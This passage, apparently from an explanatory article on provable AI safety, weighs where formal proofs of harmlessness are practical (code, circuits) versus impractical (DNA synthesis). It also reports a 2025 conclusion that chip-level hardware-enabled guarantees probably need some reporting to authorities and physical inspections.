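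Another reply is to use proofs only where good models exist and block everything else. This is realistic for many programs and circuit designs, because people built computers to follow exact rules. In biology, it would make a system nearly useless, because a DNA synthesiser that required a proof of harmlessness would reject almost every sequence. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees for a general-purpose assistant, but much weaker against proofs about the code it writes.

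Dalrymple also devised the original concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which chips would automatically check an agreed set of rules without reporting to any authority. In their 2025 report, Dalrymple, Petrie and others conclude that this is probably not feasible, at least at first, partly because a chip cannot detect malicious intent. They expect early versions to need some reporting to authorities and occasional physical inspections.
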